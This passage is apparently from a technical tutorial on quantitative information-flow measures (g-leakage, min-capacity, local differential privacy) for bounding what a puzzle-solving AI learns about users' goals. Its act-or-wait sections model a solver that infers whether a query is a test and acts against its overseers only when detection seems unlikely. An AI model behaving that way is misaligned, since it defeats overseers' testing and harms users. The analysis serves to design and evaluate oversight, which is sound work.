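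When all goals are equally likely beforehand, the divergence equals the drop in entropy, so the 0.16 and 1.19 bits above are unchanged. With an uneven prior, the two measures differ. Suppose again that 70 percent of users are planning transit and 10 percent have each of the other goals. Before any query, the solver guesses transit.

| Query | Probability of this query | Chance that the new best guess is right | Leak, older measure | Leak, new measure |
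|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 62.5% | 84% | +14 points | 0 |
| Placement | 10% | 75% | +5 points | +75 points |
| Scheduling | 27.5% | 64% | −6 points | 0 |
| Average | | 77.5% | +7.5 points | +7.5 points |

A placement problem shows that the user is not planning transit. The solver's old guess now has no chance of being right and its new guess, chip layout, has a 75 percent chance, so the new measure puts the leak at 75 points. The older measure counts only the rise in the best guess's chance of being right, from 70 to 75 percent, so it gives 5 points. After a routing or scheduling problem the solver still guesses transit, so it has learned nothing useful for making one guess. Soares and colleagues prove that the two measures have the same average, so an analyst can use the ordinary average before the system runs and the new measure while it is running.

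The older measure also misleads when somebody adds a filter. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a program reports a secret yes-or-no answer correctly two times in three, and a filter then changes half of the yeses to no. When the filter changes a yes to no, someone who saw the raw yes would be 2/3 sure of yes, while someone who sees the filtered no is only 5/9 sure of no, so the filter seems to have protected the secret. But if the true answer is no, the first person guesses wrongly and the second correctly. An interface that randomises users' problems can't increase what the solver learns on average, but in a particular case it may happen to lead the solver to the right goal.

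The new measure depends on knowing which of two states of belief is better informed, and this can't be determined from the probabilities alone. A solver is clearly better informed after a query than before it. An analyst who knows the user's real goal is better informed than the solver at either point, and can still find a negative leak. Suppose four users in five want a bus network, and one of those users sends a fluid-flow problem. The solver switches its guess from the bus network to the flood barrier and is wrong. Soares and colleagues treat a result like this as a gain for privacy on that run, although the solver was right to switch given what it could see.

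### Which measure for which question

Min-entropy leakage is the right measure if the worry is that the solver will act once on its best guess about the users' goal, for example by shaping a transit plan to please its reviewers. The analyst should also report the solver's chances of guessing correctly before and after seeing the problem, here 1/4 and 1/2. If the solver could try one goal after another and learn from the users' reactions which is right, guessing entropy fits better. If the threat depends on near misses or on how much the solver loses by guessing wrong, the analyst needs a gain function, a table of what each action is worth to the solver.

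Shannon leakage suits the broader question of how far the queries move the solver's beliefs about the users' goals. It includes small shifts that have not yet changed the solver's best guess, which makes it useful when the same users will send more queries. A low figure does not guarantee that the solver cannot name any user's goal, because the figure can be low even when a few users' goals are completely exposed. To find those users, the analyst has to compute the leakage for each query.

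## Describing what the solver could do with the knowledge

Min-entropy leakage measures the threat from a solver that benefits only if it guesses the user's exact goal in one try. But a solver could also shape an answer to suit two likely goals, or misbehave only when it is fairly sure that nobody is testing it. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced a measure that covers such cases. The analyst lists the actions open to the observer, here the solver, and assigns each one a value to the observer for each possible secret. This table of values is called a *gain function*, usually written g.

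### From a table of gains to a leak

The prior g-vulnerability is the expected gain from the best action the solver can choose before it sees a query:

Vg(goal) = max Σ P(goal) × g(action, goal)

The sum runs over the goals and the maximum over the actions. After a query, the solver can choose again using its posterior. The posterior g-vulnerability is the expected gain from the best action after each query, averaged over the queries. Bayes' rule simplifies it as before:

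Vg(goal | query) = Σ max Σ P(goal) × P(query | goal) × g(action, goal)

Here the outer sum runs over the queries. The g-leakage is the rise from the first figure to the second, measured as either a ratio (the multiplicative version) or a difference (the additive version). Analysts usually take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio to get bits. Neither version can show a loss on average, because the solver can always ignore the query.

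Suppose the solver's gain is 1 if it guesses the goal correctly, 1/2 if it confuses transit planning with evacuation planning, and 0 for any other mistake. Confusing those two still has some value because both concern moving people. Before a query, the solver's best guess is transit or evacuation, with an expected gain of 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. After a routing problem, guessing transit gives 3/7 + 1/2 × 2/7 = 4/7. After a placement problem, guessing chip layout gives 3/4, and after a scheduling problem, guessing evacuation gives 2/5 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/2. The average of these gains, weighted by the probability of each problem type, is 19/32, or about 0.59. The leak is therefore 0.22 as a difference, or 0.66 bits as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio.

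### The standard kinds

If the gain is 1 for naming the secret exactly and 0 otherwise, g-vulnerability is the ordinary chance of guessing right, and the multiplicative version of leakage is min-entropy leakage. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, 2013) describes other gain functions. For an approximate guess, such as a location on a map, the gain is 1 minus the distance from the truth. For a partial guess, the gain is 1 if the leading digits are right. For a guess about a property, such as a person's gender, the actions are the possible values of that property. For a guess in three tries, each action is a set of three values, with a gain of 1 if the secret is in the set.

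Other gain functions penalize wrong guesses. One, from Boston University course slides, gives 1 for a right guess, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to guess. With these gains, the solver in the four-goal example would guess only if some goal had a probability above 1/2. That happens only after a placement problem, when chip layout has a probability of 3/4, so the solver's value rises from 0 to 1/4 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 1/8.

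The next table applies five gain functions without penalties to the same channel and prior.

| What earns a gain | Value before | Value after | Difference | Ratio in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the goal in one try | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Naming it in two tries | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Naming it in three tries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Naming it, with half credit for a near miss | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
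| Saying whether the user is moving people | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The ratio is largest for a solver with one try, and the difference is largest with two. An extra try improves the solver's chances both before and after the query, which lowers the ratio even where the query adds more successes.

Gain functions can also measure the difference between Smith's all-or-nothing program and his third program, which have the same min-entropy leakage. Lecture slides from École Polytechnique compare them using two gain functions. With eight guesses, an observer always succeeds against the third program, but only about one time in eight against the all-or-nothing program. If a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains, the observer gains nothing from the third program and an average of 1/8 from the all-or-nothing program.

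### A thousand passwords

The first theory of g-leakage used only ratios, and an example from the 2012 paper shows what ratios leave out. A database holds the passwords of 1,000 users, each 10 bits long and chosen uniformly at random. A program picks a user at random and publishes that user's number and password. Chatzikokolakis considers three observers: one who wants the whole database, one who wants a particular user's password, and one who would accept any user's password.

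| What the observer wants | Chance before | Chance after | Ratio in bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole database | 2^−10000 | 2^−9990 | 10 | less than 2^−9990 |
| One chosen user's password | 0.00098 | 0.00198 | 1.016 | 0.001 |
| Any user's password | 0.00098 | 1 | 10 | 0.999 |

The program leaks 10 bits to the observer who wants everything, but that observer still has no realistic chance of success. It also leaks 10 bits to the observer who would take anybody's password, who is now certain to have one. Only the difference between the chances of success before and after the leak distinguishes the two cases. Alvim and colleagues used this example in their 2014 paper to argue for the additive version, though they also suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

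The same thing can happen with users' goals. If a faulty interface attached a random user's project plan to the query stream, the plan would be of very little use to a solver trying to please a particular reviewer, but it would give a solver looking for anyone it could influence everything it needed.

If the gains are in money, the additive version gives the most the observer should pay for the observation. Alvim and colleagues point out that this is therefore the relevant figure for an attacker deciding whether an attack is worthwhile.

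The difference between gains depends on the unit they are measured in, so the unit has to be stated. The ratio doesn't depend on the unit, but unlike the difference, it changes when the same number is added to every gain, so it needs a scale with a meaningful zero. A chance of success has a meaningful zero, but a scale of rewards and penalties often doesn't.

### Tests and real use

A solver that could tell tests from real use could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. In the four-goal example, the obvious gain function gives 1 for guessing correctly whether a query is a test. Before any query, the solver guesses real use and is right with probability 3/4. No query raises the probability of a test above 2/5, so real use is always the better guess and the solver is still right 3/4 of the time. By this measure, one query leaks nothing about testing, though a second query can change this.

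Alvim and colleagues discuss a medical case with the same structure. One person in 125 has a cancer, and a test flags 90 percent of those who have it and 7 percent of those who do not. After a positive result, the chance of cancer rises from 0.8 percent to about 9 percent, so "no cancer" remains the best guess and the min-entropy leakage is zero. The test can still be useful, since a 9 percent chance may be enough to justify treatment. When Alvim and colleagues replace the guess with a choice between treating and not treating, the best plan is to treat after a positive result and not after a negative one, and the test's value is greater than zero.

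The solver's corresponding choice is whether to wait or to act, where acting means doing something its overseers would forbid. Suppose that acting scores 1 in real use and −4 in a test, because the solver is caught, and that waiting scores 0. Acting then scores higher on average only if the probability of a test is below 1/5.

| Query | Probability of a test | Expected gain from acting | Best action |
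|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | −1/4 | Wait |
| Routing | 1/7 | 2/7 | Act |
| Placement | 1/4 | −1/4 | Wait |
| Scheduling | 2/5 | −1 | Wait |

Without a query, the solver waits and earns nothing. Acting is worth 2/7 when a routing problem arrives, which happens 7/16 of the time, so the solver's value rises from 0 to 7/16 × 2/7 = 1/8. The additive leakage is 1/8 of the value of a successful act to the solver. The multiplicative leakage is undefined because the prior value is zero.

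The analyst could get a ratio by shifting and rescaling the gains. The 2012 paper requires gains between 0 and 1, which the analyst can get by adding 4 to each gain and dividing by 5. Acting then earns 1 in real use and 0 in a test, and waiting earns 0.8. The solver's value rises from 0.8 to 0.825, an increase of 0.04 bits. Adding 1 to the original gains instead gives 0.17 bits. The solver makes the same choices in every version, so the figure to report is the difference between its two values, with its unit.

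The difference of 1/8 is a poor measure of what happens to the users. *Posterior vulnerability and leakage* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) notes that the right gain function depends partly on who "we" are and how much it matters to us that the secret stays hidden. The solver's gains determine when it acts, but the harm to users may be far larger than its gain, so how often it acts also matters. Before it sees any queries, this solver never acts. With one query, it acts whenever it receives a routing problem, which half of all real users send. Only a quarter of tests are routing problems, so the solver will behave well in three tests out of four. If the testers sent the same mix of problems as real users do, which is half routing, a quarter placement and a quarter scheduling, a query would leave the probability of a test at 1/4 and the solver would always wait.

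### Which measures fit this form

Some measures of vulnerability might not come from any table of gains. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) shows that any such measure fails at least one of two simple conditions, continuity and convexity. A measure is continuous if a tiny change in the prior never makes the vulnerability jump. To see what convexity requires, suppose the users come from two departments with different mixes of goals. A solver that knows which department a user belongs to should do at least as well, on average, as one that knows only the combined mix. A measure is convex if it meets this requirement for every possible pair of mixes.

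Alvim and colleagues prove that every finite, non-negative g-vulnerability is continuous and convex, and that any measure with these properties is the g-vulnerability of some gain function. The act-or-wait example shows why g-vulnerability is convex. If p is the probability of a test, acting is worth 1 − 5p and waiting is worth 0. Both are straight lines when plotted against p, and the vulnerability at each p is the height of the higher line. It falls from 1 to 0 as p goes from 0 to 1/5, then stays at 0. The maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex.

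Conversely, any convex curve can be turned into a set of actions. At every point, the curve is the highest of the straight lines that touch it from below. Each line can serve as an action, and its heights at p = 0 and p = 1 are the rewards for that action in real use and in a test. The same argument works for four goals, with flat surfaces in place of lines. A smooth curve needs infinitely many lines, so some measures need infinitely many actions.

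Leakage measures such as Shannon entropy and guessing entropy differ only in what they assume the observer can do with its knowledge and how they score the result. For Shannon entropy, the observer states a probability for every secret and is scored with the same logarithmic penalty as in the measure for single queries. In the 2014 paper, Alvim and colleagues show that the additive leakage is then exactly the mutual information. For guessing entropy, the observer chooses an order in which to try the secrets, and the loss is the number of tries.

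A company might count a goal as exposed only if the solver can name it with a probability of at least 2/3. Alvim and colleagues give this kind of threshold as an example of a measure that violates both continuity and convexity. It can also make the measured leak negative. Suppose, as before, that 70 percent of users are planning transit and 10 percent have each of the other goals. Every user counts as exposed before any query, since the solver can already name the goal with a probability of 70 percent. After a scheduling problem that probability is only 64 percent, so the 27.5 percent of users who send one no longer count as exposed. The exposed share falls from 100 to 72.5 percent even though the solver has learned more. The act-or-wait solver also has a threshold, at a test probability of 1/5, but its gain grows gradually from zero once it crosses that threshold.

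The vulnerability measure must be convex if the analyst averages it over the queries and requires that leakage is never negative. If the analyst instead scores a system by its most revealing query, a weaker condition is enough, and some measures that meet it are not g-vulnerabilities. Alvim and colleagues say that their axioms are useful mainly for showing which properties depend on which others, and that they do not regard the axioms as self-evident truths.

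Vulnerability must be finite, which also rules out unlimited stakes. If the solver could bet any amount on whether a query is a test, winning the amount if right and losing it if wrong, even a probability slightly different from 1/2 would give it an unlimited expected gain. An analyst therefore has to choose how much the solver could win or lose by an action, and the additive leakage grows in proportion to those amounts.

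### Nobody knows the solver's gain function

All of this assumes that somebody can write the table. The École Polytechnique slides raise the question of how confident an analyst can be about what an adversary values. This is even harder to know for a solver. A password thief plainly wants passwords, but a system trained to solve puzzles may not want anything, and if it does, its developers may not know what. Nobody can show that being caught is exactly four times as bad for the solver as a successful act is good.

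The gain function doesn't have to be a theory of the solver's motives, though. It can describe something the analyst wants to rule out, and the calculation then gives the most that any solver could achieve at it with one query. A solver that follows some cruder rule will earn less. This reply covers the motive but leaves the numbers in the table open, and they matter. In the act-or-wait example, the analyst can vary the cost of being caught and keep everything else fixed:

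| Cost of being caught | Solver's value before | Solver's value after | Leak | Real users it acts against, before and after | Tests that catch it, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 1/16 | 100%, 75% | 100%, 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0%, 50% | 0%, 25% |
| 5 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0%, 50% | 0%, 25% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

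The leak is largest, at 3/16, when the cost is 3. Without the query, a solver with that cost is indifferent between acting and waiting, so a small piece of evidence is enough to decide the matter. The query has no value to a reckless solver, which would act anyway, or to a very cautious one, which would wait anyway. An analyst who doesn't know the cost can report 3/16 as the worst case for this kind of action.

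A leak can also help the users. When the cost is 2, a solver without a query acts against everyone, so a single test is certain to expose it. With a query, it holds back after scheduling problems, so it acts against fewer real users but passes half of its tests. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the overseers would have shut it down after the first failed test. This can't be determined from the solver's gain, so the analyst should also report how often the solver would act and how often tests would catch it.

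Analysts can therefore practically use several gain functions, at least for a small channel, because they compute the probabilities once and reuse them for each function. They can then see which conclusions hold for all of them. In the four-goal example, one query doubles the chance of naming the goal, never helps a solver that only has to label queries as tests or real use, and helps an act-or-wait solver only if the penalty for being caught is between 1.5 and 6. Someone deciding whether to allow the interface would find these results more useful than a single figure in bits.

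The rows of the table are harder to get right, because the analyst can include only actions that somebody has thought of. A solver much more capable than its analysts might find others, and the value of information can change after the assessment. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a person's favourite dish, which may be harmless to reveal today but not once researchers link diet to a disease. Similarly, the file format of a query might reveal little until somebody publishes a list of which organisations use it. Adding more tables does not solve this. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) and related work seek guarantees that hold when the designer does not know what the observer is trying to guess, and some limits on multiplicative leakage hold for every gain function.

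## Bounding leakage without knowing the prior or the solver's aims

An analyst who knows neither the solver's prior nor its gain function can still work out the most that a channel could leak under any prior and gain function. Researchers call such a worst case a *capacity*. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) defines three capacities: one over all priors for a fixed gain function, one over all gain functions for a fixed prior, and one over both. Each can measure the leak as a ratio or a difference. Ratios are much easier to handle, because one sum over the channel table bounds all three ratio capacities.

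### The sum of the column maxima

Take a solver that guesses the goal once, and leave its prior open. The largest min-entropy leakage it can get from the channel is the *min-capacity*. The formula for the chance of guessing right after a query was

V(goal | query) = Σ max [P(goal) × P(query | goal)]

No goal has a prior probability above V(goal), the probability of the likeliest one. Putting V(goal) in place of P(goal) can therefore only raise the sum:

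V(goal | query) ≤ V(goal) × Σ max P(query | goal)

The sum on the right takes the largest entry in each column of the channel table and adds them up. If all the goals are equally likely, P(goal) equals V(goal) for every goal and the two sides are equal. So the limit is exact, and

min-capacity = log2( Σ max P(query | goal) )

*Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) gave this formula. In the four-goal example, the column maxima are 3/4 for routing, 3/4 for placement and 1/2 for scheduling, which add up to 2. The min-capacity is therefore 1 bit, so one query can at most double the solver's chance of guessing the goal correctly. With four equally likely goals, the chance doubles from 25 to 50 percent. When 70 percent of users are planning transit, it rises only from 70 to 77.5 percent.

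The prior in this calculation is how often users actually have each goal. A solver with mistaken beliefs about the prior can more than double its chance of guessing the goal correctly, because it starts from a worse guess. But after seeing the query, its chance still can't exceed twice that of the best guess a solver that knew the prior could have made beforehand.

With this formula, dividing goals more finely does not by itself raise the min-capacity. If each goal splits into eight variants that produce identical problems, the table gains 28 rows but the largest entry in each column stays the same, so the min-capacity is still 1 bit. New goals raise it only if they make some query more likely than every existing goal does. Because no entry exceeds 1 and each row sums to 1, the column maxima can't add up to more than the number of queries or the number of goals.

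The limit of doubling applies to the average over queries, so a single query can exceed it. Suppose one user in a million were laying out a chip and the rest were planning transit. A placement problem would raise the probability of chip layout from one in a million to certainty, but such problems would be so rare that they would barely change the average.

### The same limit for every gain function

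The same sum limits g-leakage, as long as no gain is negative. In the formula for the solver's expected gain after a query, replace each P(query | goal) with the largest entry in its column:

Vg(goal | query) = Σ max Σ P(goal) × P(query | goal) × g(action, goal)

≤ Σ [max P(query | goal)] × [max Σ P(goal) × g(action, goal)]

= Σ max P(query | goal) × Vg(goal)

Each replacement raises a probability or leaves it unchanged, so no term shrinks. The largest entry in a column is the same for every goal, so it can move outside the inner sum. The remaining factor in each column is the solver's best expected gain without a query, Vg(goal). The expected gain after a query is therefore at most the expected gain before it multiplied by the sum of the column maxima, for every prior and every non-negative gain function.

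Alvim and colleagues proved this in 2012 and call it the Miracle Theorem. It explains why none of the gain functions without penalties in the four-goal example gave more than 1 bit. The limit on the ratio is valid even if the analyst has missed some action the solver could take or can't guess what the solver values. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) points out that information theorists call the same quantity maximal leakage.

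An uneven prior can make a channel look safer than it is. The min-entropy leakage of the cancer test is zero because "no cancer" is the best guess whatever the result. Alvim and colleagues show that some gain function always recovers the full min-capacity, provided that every secret has nonzero probability. This function rewards a correct guess in inverse proportion to how common the secret is. With a reward of 1 for identifying cancer and 1/124 for identifying its absence, the same test leaks 0.87 bits. In the four-goal example with 70 percent transit planners, the corresponding solver values identifying any other user's goal seven times as highly as identifying a transit planner's. Before a query, its expected gain is 0.1 whichever goal it guesses. Afterwards, its best expected gain is 0.2, so the query leaks one bit.

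If the analyst knows the gain function but not the prior, the worst-case leakage can be less than the min-capacity. For example, a solver that aims only to learn whether the user is moving people can gain at most 0.81 bits from one query, which happens when half the users are planning transit and half are laying out chips. With four equally likely goals it gains 0.58 bits, so the uniform prior isn't always the worst. Alvim and colleagues say it is unclear whether the worst prior can be found efficiently in general.

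The theorem fails for the act-or-wait solver as first described, because one of the solver's gains is negative. Replacing a probability with a larger one makes a negative term more negative, so the inequality no longer follows. The inequality is also false here, since no multiple of the solver's starting value of 0 reaches 1/8. The theorem holds for the version with gains between 0 and 1, but its bound there is 1.6, twice the starting value of 0.8. No action can earn more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing.

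### Shannon leakage

Shannon capacity is the largest Shannon leakage over all priors. It measures how much information a channel can carry reliably over many uses. Min-capacity is never smaller than Shannon capacity, but this needs a separate proof because Shannon leakage corresponds to a gain function whose values can be arbitrarily negative.

Shannon leakage is the average, over goals and queries, of log2( P(query | goal) / P(query) ). An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so Shannon leakage is at most log2 of the average of P(query | goal) / P(query). Replacing P(query | goal) with the column maximum cannot lower this average, which becomes Σ P(query) × (column maximum) / P(query). The P(query) factors cancel, so Shannon leakage is at most log2 of the sum of the column maxima.

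The four-goal channel has a Shannon capacity of 0.66 bits and a min-capacity of 1 bit. The channel reaches its Shannon capacity when about 46 percent of users are laying out chips, 43 percent are planning evacuations and the rest are planning transit. The two capacities are equal when the goal determines the query.

### Limits on the difference

When leakage is measured as a difference, Alvim and colleagues have to restrict the gains, because the difference grows in proportion to them. They require that the gain from any one action vary by at most 1 across goals. If the real gains vary by up to 100, the analyst multiplies the result by 100.

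When the analyst knows the prior and leaves the gain function open, the worst case has a simple form:

Σ P(query) × ½ Σ |P(goal | query) − P(goal)|

This is the average distance between the solver's probabilities before and after a query. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of entries in the channel table. With four equally likely goals, the distance is 3/14 after a routing problem, 1/2 after a placement problem and 3/10 after a scheduling problem. The weighted average is 5/16, or about 0.31. A solver allowed two guesses at the goal reaches this limit exactly, since its chance of guessing correctly rises from 0.50 to 0.81. The limit also holds when some gains are negative, because adding the same constant to every gain leaves the difference unchanged.

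The opposite case, where the solver makes a single guess and only the prior is unknown, is much harder. Braun and colleagues showed that the worst case always occurs when some group of goals is equally likely and every other goal is ruled out. For a group of n goals, the solver's chance of guessing correctly rises by (sum of column maxima within the group − 1) / n. With four goals, the worst cases are an even split between chip layout and transit planning and an even split between chip layout and evacuation planning. Each raises the solver's chance by 3/8, from 1/2 to 7/8. Four goals make only 15 possible groups, but 40 goals make more than a trillion.

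Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether the worst rise reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. A fast general method is therefore unlikely, because it would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast solution. Their proof shows that such a method could find large collections of sets with no members in common. For users' goals, this is like finding the largest group of goals whose problems never overlap, because a solver could always tell those goals apart. Alvim and colleagues suggest that standard optimisation software may still cope with many real cases.

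### Counting the queries an interface allows

All of these calculations need the channel table, and for real users nobody has one. If the goal completely determines the query, though, each column that can occur has a maximum of 1, so the sum is just the number of possible queries, as in Mestel's rule. If users with the same goal sometimes send different queries, the maxima are at most 1 and the count is still an upper limit. The analyst therefore needs to know only what the interface lets through:

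| What the solver receives | Possible queries | Most that one query can leak |
|---|---|---|
| One of three kinds of problem | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of 1,024 problem templates | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A template and one whole number from 1 to 1,000 | about a million | 20 bits |
| A template and ten such numbers | about 10^33 | 110 bits |
| 200 tokens of free text | about 10^940 | about 3,100 bits |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read. Each token can carry up to log2(50,000) = 15.6 bits. Singling out one person from everyone alive takes only 33 bits, so a limit of 3,100 bits would still allow the solver to learn who the user is and exactly what they want.

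The count may greatly overstate the leak. If users wrote in the same way whatever their goals, the capacity of 200 tokens would be zero. The program that publishes a random user's number and password is a smaller example. It has 1,024,000 possible outputs, so counting them gives a bound of 20 bits, but no output has a probability above 1/1,000 for any database. The column maxima add up to 1,024, so the capacity is 10 bits. To claim a similar reduction for free text, an analyst would need probabilities for far more messages than anyone could list.

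Even a limit of 10 bits is too loose for a secret with few values. It allows the solver's chance of guessing the secret to rise by a factor of up to 1,024, and a solver that starts at 1/4 needs only a factor of 4 to be certain. So the menu of templates guarantees nothing about which of the four goals a user has. The menu does help if the secret is one of a million equally likely projects, since the solver's chance of naming the right one can't exceed about one in a thousand. If one of those projects accounted for a tenth of all users, the menu would again guarantee nothing. The capacity doesn't depend on the prior, but to limit the solver's chance of guessing correctly after seeing the problem, the analyst needs an upper limit on that chance beforehand.

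A useful interface must therefore allow few possible queries compared with the factor by which the solver's chance of guessing correctly would have to grow to reach certainty. For the four goals, that means at most three possible queries, or some added randomness. The count must also include timing. If the solver sees the second at which a template arrives on a given day, the time alone could carry 16.4 bits, more than the choice among 1,024 templates. Releasing queries only on the hour cuts this to 4.6 bits, and always sending exactly one query at noon cuts it to zero.

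The menu also has to be the same whatever the users want. If the operators write templates for a flood agency after learning what it needs, the list of templates reveals something about those needs before anybody picks one. Users could still write free text if a separate program chose the closest template. The limit would hold however much the text revealed to that program, provided the solver received only the template. The drawback is for users whose problem isn't on the menu. The limit also applies to one query at a time, and capacity grows as the same users send more.

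### Adding noise

An interface with few possible queries can lower its capacity further by sometimes sending a different query from the one the user chose. Researchers have studied this kind of randomisation most closely for collecting statistics. In *local differential privacy*, each person's device randomises an answer before sending it, so the collector can estimate how common each answer is without being sure of anyone's. A parameter ε sets the strength of the protection by requiring that no report be more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another.

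*Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) computes the sum of the column maxima for seven such protocols, from a family with versions in Google's Chrome browser, Apple's operating systems and Windows. It also shows that dividing this sum by the number of possible answers gives a success rate already in use for attacks on these protocols. Its calculation for one of them, local hashing, corrected a published formula that gave wrong values when there were few possible answers.

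Protocols with the same ε can leak different amounts. In their example of randomised response, a device with three possible answers reports the true answer half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so e^ε is 2. The column maxima add up to 1.5, so the collector's chance of guessing the answer can rise from 33 to 50 percent. Symmetric unary encoding instead sends a separately randomised yes or no for each possible answer. With the same ε, their formula gives a sum of 1.27, and the collector's chance can rise only to 42 percent.

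The parameter ε limits the factor for the single most revealing report, while the column maxima limit only its average. The four-goal channel has a min-capacity of 1 bit but no finite ε, because some goals never produce certain kinds of problem. An analyst concerned about the rare user whose problem fully reveals their goal should check ε as well as min-capacity.

Suppose the four-goal interface passed on the true kind of problem half the time and each of the other two kinds a quarter of the time. The column maxima would fall to 7/16, 7/16 and 6/16, which add up to 1.25, so the min-capacity would be 0.32 bits. If the goals are equally likely, the solver's chance of naming the right one would be at most 5/16 instead of 1/2. But half the answers would be to problems the user didn't have. Averaging over many people can correct for random reports when collecting statistics, but it wouldn't help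 a user who needs a bus route.

Noise does less damage when it changes a number only slightly. *Optimal Additive Integer Masks for One-Guess Vulnerability under an Absolute-Moment Budget* (Pääkkönen, 2026) works out how best to choose a random whole number to add to a secret one, given a limit on the average size of the error. The solver knows how the noise works, sees one noisy value and guesses the secret once.

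If the secret is one of m consecutive numbers, the smallest possible sum of the column maxima is 1 + (m − 1) × h, where h is the probability of the most likely error. When the noise's distribution is centred on each possible secret in turn, the highest probabilities at each output form a curve with two sloping sides and a flat top. The sides and one copy of the peak add up to 1, and the rest of the flat top adds m − 1 more copies of the peak. The best noise therefore has the lowest peak the error limit allows. For an average absolute error of 1, it gives errors of −1, 0 and 1 a probability of 1/4 each, and errors of −2 and 2 a probability of 1/8 each.

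Applied to the number of stops in a transit problem, with 100 equally likely values, the formula gives:

| Average error allowed | Chance of naming the number | Min-capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.6 bits |
| 1 | 26% | 4.7 bits |
| 5 | 6% | 2.6 bits |
| 10 | 3.5% | 1.8 bits |

The same noise gives the lowest min-capacity for every prior that allows all 100 values, but an analyst who knows the prior can sometimes choose noise that leaks less. In Pääkkönen's example, the secret is yes or no, coded as 0 and 1. The probability of 0 is 70 percent, and the average error is at most 0.3. Noise that adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability has the lowest possible min-capacity, but the solver is still right 85 percent of the time. Noise that only adds 1 has the same min-capacity, and the solver is right 79 percent of the time. With an average error of 0.75, the best noise removes the solver's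 advantage on average, so the solver is right only 70 percent of the time, as it would be if it always guessed 0.

Pääkkönen's full solution covers only evenly spread numbers and a yes-or-no secret, with one release and one guess. He reports using AI tools to help develop the proofs, and publishes scripts that recompute the paper's numbers. The result is much newer than the column-maximum formula, so others have had less time to check it.

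The error measure is the part that fits a solver least well. It treats an error of 10 as ten times as bad as an error of 1, which may be about right for passenger numbers in a transit problem. But a chip layout with one component too few doesn't work at all, so its users could accept almost no noise in the component count.

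## Bounding what leaks about things the problems never mention

The limits so far apply only to what the solver learns about the users' goal. But a routing problem can also help the solver work out who sent it, even if it never mentions the client. If the problem suggests that the goal is transit planning, the client is more likely to be a city than a chip company. Many other facts correlate with a goal, and an analyst can't list them all, so a useful limit has to cover every one of them.

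### An aim that no useful database can meet

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet this aim. Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive and a database gives women's average heights by nationality. Somebody who has heard that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out her height. They could have learned little from the remark alone. Leaving Gross out of the database would not protect her.

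Dwork's proof constructs a remark like this for any useful database. A database is useful only if it gives readers answers they could not have predicted. Someone who knows the data can turn those answers into random-looking bits and use them as a one-time pad, a secret key as long as the message it hides. They encrypt a sensitive fact with this key and tell the reader the result, which is useless by itself. A reader who consults the database can then rebuild the key and recover the fact. Noise in the answers doesn't prevent this if most of them are still right, because error correction can recover the key.

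The same thing can happen with a solver. Suppose half the clients are cities and half are companies, and the number of stops in a problem is equally likely to be even or odd for both kinds of client. Someone who knows both the client and the problem tells the solver either that the client is a city if the number is even and a company if it is odd, or the reverse, whichever is true. Neither the statement nor the problem alone changes the odds that the client is a city, but together they reveal whether it is.

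Encryption can hide a message from an eavesdropper because only the recipient has the key. Dwork points out that with a database, the user and the adversary are the same person. A solver is in a similar position because it has to read the problem to answer it.

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) concedes that the adversary in the proof is "arguably contrived", because somebody has to prepare the remark specially. The theorem therefore rules out perfect secrecy but doesn't show how much a typical database reveals. Dwork's response was differential privacy, which guarantees that any disclosure is about as likely whether or not a particular person's data is in the database. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) explains that this protects the data in the dataset but may allow disclosure of facts that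 are only correlated with it. Quantitative information flow instead bounds how much leaks about those correlated facts.

### Guessing the client

In the four-goal example, suppose the client is a city with probability 0.9 if the goal is transit or evacuation planning, and 0.1 if it is chip layout or testing. The four goals are equally likely, so half the clients are cities, and a solver that has seen no query has a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly whether the client is a city.

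A city has each of the first two goals with probability 0.45 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The probability that it sends a routing problem is therefore 0.45 × 3/4 + 0.45 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1/4 + 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.5875. The same sum for the other entries gives a channel from clients to queries:

| Client | Routing | Placement | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.5875 | 0.05 | 0.3625 |
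| Not a city | 0.2875 | 0.45 | 0.2625 |

The column maxima add up to 1.4. Both kinds of client are equally likely, so the solver's chance of guessing the kind of client correctly rises by exactly this factor, from 0.50 to 0.70. The leak is log2(1.4), or about 0.49 bits. A placement problem reveals the most, because it leaves the solver 90 percent sure that the client is not a city.

### One limit for every correlated fact

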